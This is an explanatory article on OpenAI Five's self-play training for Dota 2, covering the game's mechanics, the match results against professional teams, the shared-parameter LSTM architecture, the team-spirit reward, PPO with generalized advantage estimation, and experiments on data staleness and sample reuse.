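# OpenAI Five: Self-Play at Dota 2 Scale and What It Shows About Reinforcement Learning Without Human Data

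## What is Dota 2, and what did OpenAI Five achieve in it?

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played the team video game Dota 2. The American company OpenAI trained it for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, by having it play against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) give the technical details in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* and describe the match as the first in which an AI beat the world champions of an esport. OpenAI also concluded that, with enough computing power, existing algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, could produce long-term strategy without records of human play to copy.

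### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. In the years to 2019, between 500,000 and a million people were playing it at any one time. It has full-time professionals, and the 2019 edition of its world championship, The International, had a prize pool of more than $35 million. Two teams of five play each match, and every player controls one character, called a hero, with its own spells and weaknesses. Before the match, the teams choose their heroes from a pool of more than a hundred in a stage called the draft. In professional play, they take turns picking heroes and banning others, and a poor draft can lose a team the match.

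The map is a square with bases in two opposite corners. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's. Three lanes connect the bases, with a river across the middle of the map and woodland between the lanes. Every thirty seconds, small groups of computer-controlled fighters called creeps set out from both bases and attack whatever they meet. Towers defend the lanes, and attackers must destroy them in sequence to open a path into the base. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How to watch Dota 2*, the creeps in each outer lane meet closer to one team's tower, which makes the lane that team's "safe lane" and the opponents' harder "offlane".

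Most of a match is a contest over gold and experience. A hero gains experience when enemies die nearby, and enough experience raises its level and gives it stronger spells. Gold from a creep goes to the hero who lands the killing blow, called the "last hit". Players can also "deny" the enemy the reward by killing their own side's creeps. Gold buys items that toughen a hero or give it new powers, and a courier delivers these items from the shop in the base.

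Teams do not share these resources equally. One hero, the carry, starts weak, takes most of the last hits and becomes the main source of damage later. The supports take less so that the carry can grow stronger, and they buy things for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal a patch of the map for a time. Kotaku Australia (2017), in a guide for new spectators, notes that a death costs a hero some gold and removes it from the map for a while, during which the other side's carry keeps earning. A dead hero can pay a steep fee to return at once (a "buyback"). Roshan, the strongest neutral monster, drops an item that revives its holder after one death, and professional teams like to have this item before they attack a base.

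Each team sees only the area near its own heroes, creeps and buildings, and "fog of war" hides the rest of the map. An enemy who disappears from a lane may have gone back to heal or may be circling through the trees to ambush someone. An average match lasts about 45 minutes, and the lead can change late in the game. Rock Paper Shotgun calls a lead of under 5,000 gold very narrow, because one good team fight can overturn it, while a lead of 10,000 usually means firm control.

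### How a program can learn it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. In Dota 2 the obvious reward is for winning, and OpenAI added smaller ones for intermediate results such as gold and destroyed towers. Training adjusts the agent's policy, a function that takes what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each action it could take next. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. These began at random values, and in the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map.

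Fog of war makes memory necessary, because the current view does not show where an enemy was heading half a minute ago. A recurrent network remembers by carrying an internal state from each step to the next. OpenAI used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network, and ran one copy for each of the five heroes.

The opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against its current self or earlier versions of itself. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted in International Business Times in 2017, said the appeal is that a program playing a copy of itself "always has an evenly matched opponent", from its first random moves up to professional level. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) adds that a system that learns by imitating examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the games improve as the player does. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go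 players in 2016, used both methods, first imitating human games and then playing itself.

### Why Dota 2 looked out of reach

OpenAI (2019) recalled choosing Dota 2 because it seemed too hard for existing deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks), so solving it would require inventing better tools. Berner and colleagues explained the difficulty by comparing Dota 2 with the board games that AI had already mastered.

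| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values the program observes at each step | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Actions available at each step | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Hidden information | none | none | everything outside the team's sight |

The first row follows from the speed of the game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made 7.5 decisions a second, or 20,250 in a 45-minute game. If the team loses, the reward for losing arrives only once, at the end, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of those thousands of decisions caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Many of the tasks they had used to test reinforcement learning lasted only hundreds of steps.

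The number of actions is so high because each action combines several choices. The network chose what to do, from about eight available options on average, and then, if that choice required it, which of up to 189 units to target, which cell of a nine-by-nine grid to aim at, and how many frames to wait. Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives the thousands of actions in the table.

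Such figures partly exaggerate the gap, because many of the 80,000 options are near-duplicates, such as walking to one spot or to the spot beside it, and most single actions in Dota 2 matter little, while almost every move in chess matters. The totals also depend on how an engineer counts. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system on 25 June of that year, it put the valid actions at about 1,000 per step, excluding the continuous parts, and described a chessboard with about 70 values, where the later paper uses 1,000. Dota 2 is far larger than the board games on either count. It is also slow to simulate, because the game's code takes milliseconds to advance one tick, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. Looking ahead by trying out continuations, as chess programs do, therefore takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI Five did no such search.

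### The record

OpenAI began with a smaller problem, the one-on-one duel that some tournaments include. Its first bot could barely play in March 2017. In early June it beat a tester rated above only 15% of players, and on 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional near the very top of the scale. A month later it was beating professionals. Arteezy, one of the world's leading players, lost to it 10–0 on 9 August, and SumaiL, the leading one-on-one specialist, lost 6–0 the next day. On 11 August it defeated Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published that day, named a team of five as the next step.

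By June 2018 the five-hero system was playing amateurs in a reduced version of the game, with both sides using the same five heroes. In May it had won one of two games against the best team of OpenAI employees, who ranked around the middle of the player population. The 6 June version won every game against that team, a group of strong spectators and a team of Valve employees. OpenAI then arranged informal matches with an amateur team at the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team at the 99th, both of which trained together. OpenAI expected its system to lose badly, but it won two of its first three games against each team.

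In July, OpenAI lifted several of the restrictions, adding wards and Roshan and widening the pool to 18 heroes. On 5 August, OpenAI Five played a public benchmark in San Francisco against five players at the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported the next day that the program won the first two games in under 25 minutes each, then lost the third after the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. Before the third game started, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%.

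Active professionals were harder to beat, and Team Secret won two of three private games against OpenAI Five on 9 August. Two weeks later, at The International in Vancouver, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team already eliminated from the tournament, and then to a team of Chinese star players. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, and the company concluded that it needed more training and fewer bugs. OG won the tournament that week.

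After that, OpenAI Five did not lose any match listed in the table below. The table follows Berner and colleagues' published list of major games and gives the program's score first.

| Date | Opponent | Games | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI employees and audience members | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Two drafts; audience chose for the program in the loss |
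| 9 August 2018 (private) | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Preset line-ups |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars | 0–1 | Preset line-ups |
| 5 October 2018 (private) | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two preset, one draft |
| 16 January 2019 (private) | SG Esports | 4–0 | One preset, one draft, two with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 (private) | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafts, one of them reversed |
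| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

The games against OG lasted 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI called the match the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream. That can only be right for the full team game, since OpenAI's own bot had beaten Dendi on stage in 2017.

Two games are a small sample, since a team exactly as good as OG would win both one time in four. The program's earlier results are better evidence. In August 2018 it won one game in five against professional teams, but from October it won all twelve of its games against four professional teams. Between equal teams, a streak of that length would happen about once in 4,096 attempts. The streak shows that the program was better at the game as OpenAI had set it up, which by the final match meant a pool of 17 heroes out of 117 and no items that let a player control several units at once. Under those limits, it also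 won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the general public in an open online event the week after the final match.

### The claim

OpenAI announced its main conclusion on 25 June 2018, long before OpenAI Five beat any professionals. It wrote that the system, with "a separate LSTM for each hero and no human data", was learning recognisable strategies. OpenAI took this to indicate that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning with large but achievable scale" and "without fundamental advances", contrary to what it had expected when the project began.

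OpenAI changed its mind about both the training data and the algorithm. It had intended to start the five-player project from human games. In August 2017 it described behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce what people did in recorded play, as a well-established first step, and it had already collected 5.8 million expert-level matches. The system it announced ten months later started from random parameters and did not learn from human replays. Many researchers, including OpenAI's, had also believed that tasks with very distant rewards would require something new, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into shorter ones with their own goals. OpenAI Five used a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. After the OG match, OpenAI said that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale."

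The win over OG made the claim much harder to dismiss, but the 2–0 score leaves three questions open. The first is what the network had learned. A program might beat champions by forming plans and carrying them out over several minutes, or by reacting so well from moment to moment that its play looks planned. The second is how much people supplied, because a system that learns without human games can still depend on rewards that people designed and scripts that buy its items. The third is how far the result generalises. Berner and colleagues conjecture that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. In 2018, OpenAI had also hoped for uses outside games.

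## How do five copies of one network play as a team?

By the time OpenAI Five beat OG, it used one network for all five heroes, although OpenAI's phrase "a separate LSTM for each hero" suggests five different ones. Berner and colleagues describe five copies of this network, one per hero, with identical parameters. Each copy kept its own memory, called the hidden state, and received an input identifying the hero it controlled. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), an independent review, gives the same description.

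The phrase misled readers in 2018. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) described each bot as a separate network of 1,024 units, and Chauhan, in the talk *OpenAI Dota 2 5v5 Agent Teardown*, asked whether the LSTMs shared any weights (parameters). OpenAI did not answer that question in its announcement, but it gave the size of the system's parameters as 58 megabytes, which suggests that the bots shared one set. An LSTM with n units needs at least 4n² parameters to connect its units to one another, so five separate LSTMs of 1,024 units would need about 21 million for these connections, or 84 megabytes at the usual four bytes each.

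That is not conclusive for June 2018. Five LSTMs could have fitted if OpenAI stored each parameter in two bytes, and OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the 6 June version shows no input identifying the controlled hero. The training run that led to the OG match could not have used five separate LSTMs, because it began on 30 June 2018 with 2,048 LSTM units and 43.4 million parameters in total, about half of what five LSTMs of that size would need.

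### From observation to action

Each replica's input came from Valve's interface for writing bots. OpenAI did not use the screen image, because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the cost of the project. At each step a replica received 14,534 numbers and yes-or-no values, plus 1,200 categories such as item names.

Most of this input described individual units. It had room for 189 of them: for each side, five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier, plus 15 neutral monsters. The data for each unit included its position, the direction it faced, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 steps. For heroes, the input also listed spells, items and temporary effects. If too many units of one kind were visible, the input included only those nearest the team's heroes. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the input repeated the data from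 the last sighting and gave the time since then.

A group of units has no natural order, and its size keeps changing. The network therefore ran every unit in a group through the same small layers, which turned each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then took the largest number in each position across the group, an operation called max-pooling. If two creeps have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7), the result is (0.9, 0.7) in either order. Max-pooling loses information, since adding a third creep with smaller numbers would not change the result. But the network also received a coarse ten-by-ten map of the battlefield with the number of creeps in each square.

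The network joined these summaries into one vector and added the embedding of the hero that the replica controlled. Until then the five replicas had done nearly the same computation, because Dota 2 teammates share the same view of the map. Their inputs differed only in the terrain around each hero, that hero's previous action and a few relative values, such as its distance from each unit.

After another layer of processing, the replicas pooled the first quarter of their vectors. In each position of that quarter, every replica received the largest value that any of the five had. Each replica kept its own values in the other three-quarters. OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the 6 August version shows 512 pooled values out of 2,048.

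The vector then entered the LSTM, a single layer that held 84% of the network's parameters and combined the new input with the hero's hidden state. Several small output layers, called heads, then made the separate choices that form an action:

- **Action.** This head gave every available action a score s by comparing the LSTM's output with that action's embedding. It converted the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b. Hand-written filters had already removed most impossible choices, such as a spell that was still recharging.
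- **Target.** This head made a similar comparison with the units' embeddings.
- **Offset.** Two numbers from −4 to +4 picked a spot on a grid around the hero or its target.
- **Delay.** A number from 0 to 3 set the game frame on which to act. The program never learned to use this well, and acting on the earliest frame worked better.

An attack needs a target but no offset, and walking needs the reverse, so training ignored whichever outputs the chosen action did not use. With at most 30 actions, the outputs had 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, although most were unavailable or meaningless at any given moment.

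Rare actions needed their own heads. Teleporting, which moves a hero across the map, happens far less often than attacking. If the two had shared a target head, attacks would have dominated its training and the network would have learned little about teleports. OpenAI had a similar problem when it used one head to choose both where to walk and where to place wards, and it later separated the two.

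The LSTM's output also fed the value function, which estimated discounted future reward. Training used this estimate to determine whether an action had turned out better than expected.

This basic design survived while the network grew about elevenfold.

| Date | LSTM units | Parameters in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | 1,024 | about 14.5 million, at four bytes each |
| 30 June 2018 | 2,048 | 43.4 million |
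| 26 August 2018 | 4,096 | 156.7 million |
| April 2019 | 4,096 | 158.5 million |

Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples an LSTM's parameters, because every unit connects to every other. OpenAI made the August change three days after its second defeat at The International, enlarging the trained network instead of starting again.

### Coordination without messages

In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. Irpan (2018), who wrote about the system two days after its announcement, at first expected each agent to need at least a report of what its teammates had just done, but then decided that the observations already contained this information. An agent can tell that a teammate has moved because its position has changed, and that it has cast a spell because it has lost mana, the energy that spells consume, and the spell has started to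 recharge.

The pooling across replicas, which appears in OpenAI's August diagram but not the June one, made such reports more direct. According to Berner and colleagues, it was meant to let each replica respond to inputs that only the others received, such as a hero's previous action. This means gwern's comment that there was "essentially no communication between the agents" fits the June version better than the one that beat OG. The later version still had no channel for sharing plans, because the pooling came before the LSTM and left the hidden states separate. Berner and colleagues did not test how much the hero-specific inputs mattered, and thought the program might have managed without them.

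The replicas also sampled their actions independently, which can split up a team. Suppose attacking the top lane and attacking the bottom lane are equally good, as long as all five heroes go together. If each hero picks a lane with probability one half, all five pick the same lane only one time in sixteen. A central controller could make one random choice for all five, but it would have to choose among combinations of actions. With 8,000 options per hero, there are 8,000⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

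Independent choices can still work well if training makes the policy strongly favour one lane, leaving little to chance. The heroes can also correct a mismatch quickly, since each replica receives its teammates' new positions within a fraction of a second.

The five heroes shared the same parameters but did not always act alike. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small additional networks to predict a hero's next targets from its hidden state. In the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes sometimes pointed to the same building. At other times only three or four heroes shared a predicted target, and the replay showed the others busy elsewhere on the map.

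### Team spirit

Shared information does not produce teamwork if training rewards each hero only for its own success. Many of OpenAI Five's rewards, including those for gold and experience, went to a single hero. A support trained on such rewards alone would learn to take last hits that its carry could use better. Sharing parameters does not fix this, because training still reinforces each action based on the reward of the hero that took it.

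OpenAI's remedy was a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns an individual reward ρ_i, and mean(ρ) is the average over its team, the reward used in training is

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ · mean(ρ)

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is still 1, so team spirit redistributes reward without adding any.

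The formula also shows when a hero does better by leaving a reward to a teammate. A hero that takes a reward of 1 keeps 1 − 0.8τ of it. If it leaves the opportunity to a teammate who earns y, it receives τy/5. Counting only these immediate rewards, the hero receives more by leaving the opportunity when y is greater than (5 − 4τ)/τ.

| τ | Kept by the hero that earns 1 | Received by each teammate | What a teammate must earn for giving up 1 to break even |
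|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

τ must equal 1 for a hero to gain from every sacrifice that helps the team as a whole. But full sharing makes early learning harder. When one hero lands a useful blow, each of the five receives a fifth of the reward, including any that did nothing to help. Each hero's training signal is noisier because it includes the luck and mistakes of the other four.

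Berner and colleagues tested this in small training runs of about a week. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. Runs with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach ratings up to about 125, but runs with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. These results support starting with a low τ and raising it, though the runs stopped far below professional level. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 is best late in training.

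OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training the agent that beat OG. In 2019 it trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun reached the same level of skill with τ at only 0.8, so that level of play did not require full sharing, though full sharing might have helped Rerun improve further.

Rerun also had trouble with Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its holder dies and can then pass to a teammate or an enemy. Rerun's skill sometimes declined when it began using the item. The original agent had encountered it only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when heroes shared less of their rewards, the item made those rewards more variable and so harder for the value function to predict.

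OpenAI also briefly tried choosing τ at random for each game and giving the network its value, hoping to encourage both selfish and selfless play. It dropped the idea but left 128 parameters for this input in the network. While debugging, a team member found that setting them to zero produced a version that won about 55% of games. Training had probably missed this improvement because it raised the win rate without noticeably raising the reward OpenAI had designed.

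### A team or one player?

By the end of training, OpenAI Five was closer to one player controlling five heroes than to a human team. Its heroes had the same policy, almost the same information and, at τ = 1, the same reward. Human teammates watch different parts of the map, have to tell each other what they notice, and may disagree about what to do next. Because every teammate in training was another copy of the same network, the copies did not have to learn to work with a partner whose habits or aims differed from their own.

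The comparison with a single player is still imperfect, because each replica had its own memory and chose its own actions. This independence let OpenAI replace some of the replicas with people, and the rest showed a "rudimentary ability" to play alongside them without having trained for it.

The close match between the replicas probably gave the program an advantage in large fights, where five heroes have to choose targets and cast spells within seconds. In an April 2019 Reddit Q&A, an OpenAI team member posting as FakePsyho credited the program with "incredible teamfight coordination" and said this made attacks by all five heroes far more dangerous than when people tried them. The win over OG is thus good evidence that copies of one policy can coordinate without a central controller, but much weaker evidence about cooperation between agents with different information or goals.

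## How did PPO and self-play train the network?

The five heroes shared one set of parameters, so anything one of them did in a game could help train the same network. Between 30 June 2018 and the match against OG, OpenAI adjusted those parameters about seven million times. Each adjustment made actions that had turned out well slightly more likely and those that had turned out badly slightly less likely. The method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm developed by OpenAI researchers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a simple way to make several updates from one batch of experience without ruining the policy. OpenAI also considered evolutionary methods and Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, but according to Berner and colleagues, PPO was the first to make any progress.

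### From rewards to better actions

PPO is a policy gradient method. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the effect that a tiny change in that parameter would have on some quantity. Here the quantity is the reward the agent can expect, and the basic estimate of its gradient is

g = average over the data of [∇ log π(a_t) × A_t]

In this formula, a_t is the action the agent took at step t, and π(a_t) is the probability the policy gave it. The term ∇ log π(a_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. A negative advantage reverses the direction and makes the action less likely.

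Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2. With the softmax function that OpenAI Five used, this one example pushes the action's score up in proportion to 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. It pushes the score of an alternative with probability 0.30 down in proportion to 2 × 0.30 = 0.6. The algorithm then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that would produce these shifts. The learning rate, which sets the length of the move, was 0.00005 for the first 42 days of Rerun.

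The formula uses the advantage instead of the raw reward because a team that is far ahead will usually keep earning reward whatever a hero does next. An algorithm that used raw reward would reinforce every action in a winning game, including the mistakes. These errors would cancel out over enough games, but subtracting the expected reward removes much of the noise immediately.

The true advantage is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it. The simplest estimate compares the value function's output before and after a single step:

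δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t, V_t is the value function's estimate at that step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. If the first estimate is 2.0, the hero then earns a reward of 0.1, and the next estimate is 2.3, then δ is about 0.4, which means the step went better than expected.

This estimate is only as good as the value function, which knows nothing at the start of training. The opposite approach adds up all the rewards that actually followed, to the end of the game, and subtracts V_t. An inaccurate value function does not bias that result, but the sum includes the luck and mistakes of every later fight. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two:

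Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ to 0 leaves only the one-step estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the sum over the whole game. OpenAI used 0.95. If the next two values of δ in the example are −0.2 and +0.1, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.1 ≈ 0.30. This calculation leaves out γ because it is so close to 1.

With λ at 0.95, a surprise 20 steps (2.7 seconds of game time) after an action counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a surprise 12 seconds after it counts for about 1%. Later events can affect the estimate only through the value function. If a hero's move prepares an attack that succeeds minutes later, the algorithm can credit the move only if the value function's estimate rises within seconds of the move.

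The short range also lets the algorithm estimate advantages from a short stretch of play, using the value function's output at the end of the stretch to estimate later rewards.

### Limiting each update

A batch of games describes the policy that played them. If an update changes the policy a lot, the same data may no longer indicate which actions are good. PPO therefore measures how far each action's probability has moved since the agent took it:

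ratio = π_new(a_t) / π_old(a_t)

It then maximises the average of

min(ratio × Â_t, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × Â_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The table shows the formula's results for an action whose old probability was 0.10, first with an advantage of +2 and then −2.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two | Effect on the action |
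|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | pushed up |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no push |
| +2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | pushed up |
| −2 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | pushed down |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no push |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | pushed down |

For the good action, the objective stops growing once the probability rises above 0.12. For the bad action, it stops growing once the probability falls below 0.08. Taking the smaller product matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If a good action's probability has fallen to 0.05, which is outside the range, the update still pushes it back up. Updates based on other examples can carry an action's probability past these limits.

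Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limits at 0.8 and 1.2, and 0.70 to 0.76 with wider or narrower limits. Without any limit it was −0.39, worse than random. Their networks had two layers of 64 units, so the experiment did not show whether the same limits would suit a network with 159 million parameters. OpenAI still used 0.8 and 1.2 in the main run, in Rerun and in its smaller experiments.

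Two more terms complete the objective. One penalises the squared error of the value function, so that its estimates improve along with the policy. The other is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out:

S = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

With eight equally likely actions, S is 2.08. If one of them has a probability of 93% and the others 1% each, S falls to 0.39. Without the bonus, a policy can stop trying alternatives once it finds a tactic that works. OpenAI multiplied S by 0.01 early in training and lowered this coefficient to 0.001 later. In its small experiments, 0.01 worked best. A coefficient of zero slowed learning but didn't prevent it, and values above 0.01 did much worse because the heroes' actions became too random.

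People still had to choose the learning rate. In the last days before The International in August 2018, OpenAI's team changed it repeatedly by hand, hoping for a late improvement. Berner and colleagues concluded that intuition under time pressure is a bad way to choose such settings.

### The training loop

OpenAI ran all this on Rapid, a general-purpose reinforcement learning system it had built and also used for other projects. Rapid split the work among separate groups of machines, so OpenAI could enlarge each group as needed.

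| Machines | Job | Number in Rerun | Number in OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout CPUs | run the Dota 2 games | 51,200 | 80,000 to 172,800 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | run the network and choose actions | 512 | 500 to 1,440 |
| Optimizer GPUs | calculate updates | 512 | 480 to 1,536 |

Rollout machines ran the games, and forward-pass GPUs ran the network. At each step, a rollout machine sent its observations to a GPU, which processed about 60 requests together and sent back the chosen actions. OpenAI ran the games at about half their normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, which increased the total amount of play.

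Every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the rollout machine sent the recorded play to an optimizer and continued the same game. Games ran at half speed, so this happened about once a minute. Each recording contained 16 samples of 16 steps. The optimizer kept up to 4,096 samples in an experience buffer and drew 120 of them at random for each update. It trained the LSTM on each sample separately, so an error could correct how the network used its memory over only 16 steps, about two seconds of play.

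At the system's largest scale, one update used

120 samples × 16 timesteps × 1,536 GPUs = 2,949,120 timesteps

That is about 109 hours of Dota 2, with five heroes acting at every timestep. For part of the run, OpenAI used 128 samples per GPU, which raised the batch to 3,145,728 timesteps. Rerun used 512 optimizers and a batch of 983,040 timesteps.

A batch of this size helps because a single moment of play is weak evidence. A hero may attack at the wrong time and still survive because an opponent made a worse mistake. Much of this luck cancels out when averaged over millions of timesteps. Each GPU calculated a gradient from its own samples. The system then averaged these gradients and applied the same change to every copy of the network, which had the same effect as processing the whole batch on one machine.

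Each update took about two seconds. After every 32 updates, the optimizers published a new version of the parameters to the controller, a central store that also held the data needed to stop and restart the run. The forward-pass GPUs checked the controller often and switched to the newest version, even in the middle of a game. Games ran at half speed, so a 45-minute game took about an hour and a half, and the network that finished it could be dozens of versions newer than the one that started it.

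### Why the data had to be fresh

Rollouts and optimizers ran asynchronously, without waiting for each other. By the time an optimizer used a sample, the network might already have changed. Berner and colleagues call this delay staleness and measure it in versions. If version N played the game and the optimizers are now updating version M, the staleness is M − N.

Early in the project, the rollout machines played whole games before sending any data. The data could be several hours old when it reached the optimizers, and by then the network had gone through thousands of updates. Gradients calculated from such old data were often useless or harmful. Sending 34-second recordings shortened the delay to a minute or two. Tests showed that even this delay mattered, although OpenAI had expected it to have little effect because the learning rate was small and the batches were enormous.

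The tests were week-long runs like those for team spirit, with one eighth of Rerun's batch size. OpenAI changed one setting at a time and counted how many versions the agent needed to reach TrueSkill ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175. Four runs with identical settings differed by about two points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the other results, most of which come from a single run per setting. The results cover early training only.

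OpenAI made data stale on purpose by having the rollout machines hold their recordings in a queue before sending them. A staleness of about eight versions slowed learning markedly, although that delay was only a few minutes in a run that lasted months. OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 in the main system.

PPO's clip helps to explain why a few minutes mattered. In the usual form of the algorithm, π_old is the policy that produced the data. PPO uses it to correct for the difference between the old and new policies, and the clip measures how far the new policy has moved from it. When the data is stale, the clip therefore keeps the policy close to an outdated version of itself. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, 2021) separated the two uses by measuring the change from a more recent policy. PPO then still performed well on data from several iterations earlier,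 whereas the standard form quickly got worse.

The second set of tests varied sample reuse, the average number of times the optimizers used each piece of data. OpenAI raised it by cutting the rollout machines to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their original number while keeping the optimizers the same. Using data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. In the run with the most reuse, measured at 6.3, the agent levelled off below a rating of 75, well short of the simple scripted bot's 105.

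This result is surprising because Schulman and colleagues designed PPO partly to get several rounds of updates out of the same data. Some of the damage may have come from less varied data, since OpenAI was using an eighth of the rollout machines and so running an eighth as many games at once. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of reusing the data more heavily.

Producing twice as much data as usual, with a measured reuse of 0.57, gave the best results of all after about 5,000 versions. This makes sense because the optimizers drew samples at random. If the draws were independent, an average reuse of 1 would leave about 37% of samples unused and use about 26% of them more than once. Extra data reduces the repeats, but OpenAI judged the gain modest given that it required twice as many rollout machines and forward-pass GPUs. OpenAI aimed for a reuse of about 1 in its main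 experiments, but the actual figure for OpenAI Five ranged from 0.8 to 2.7.

OpenAI also tried removing both problems with a synchronous run, in which the optimizers used only data from the current version and used each sample at most once. This run improved about as much per version as the normal system. But the normal system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in real time because its machines did not have to wait for one another, so a small delay was worth accepting.

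Developers of language models now face the same choice, because their models also vary widely in how long they take to produce the answers they learn from. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that allowing older data slowed early learning, most of all when the data could be up to eight policy updates old, the largest limit they tried. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of eight climbed to a score of about 0.34 and then collapsed to 0.14, while a run with a lag of one stayed near 0.30. These lags are not equivalent to OpenAI's, because eight versions of OpenAI's network cover 256 gradient steps.

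Old data still has some value, however. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which studied an algorithm closely related to PPO, found that widening the limits on the ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning on very stale data. The standard clip had been discarding useful examples along with harmful ones. *DORA* (2026) found almost no loss of quality when data was allowed to be up to three versions old, but its analysis mainly compared how often old and new answers were correct, which is a narrower test than how well a model learns from them.

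The harm from staleness also depends on how far each update moves the policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronisations. If something similar holds for Dota 2, OpenAI's tests may overstate the harm from staleness late in training, because they used a learning rate of 0.00005, fifty times the main run's final rate of 0.000001.

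### Choosing opponents

Fresh data is of limited use if every game is against the same kind of opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the latest version of an agent always plays rock. Training against rock favours paper, training against paper favours scissors, and training against scissors favours rock. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. It also loses strategies it had already learned, so the version that plays scissors no longer plays paper, which beats rock. OpenAI called this risk strategy collapse.

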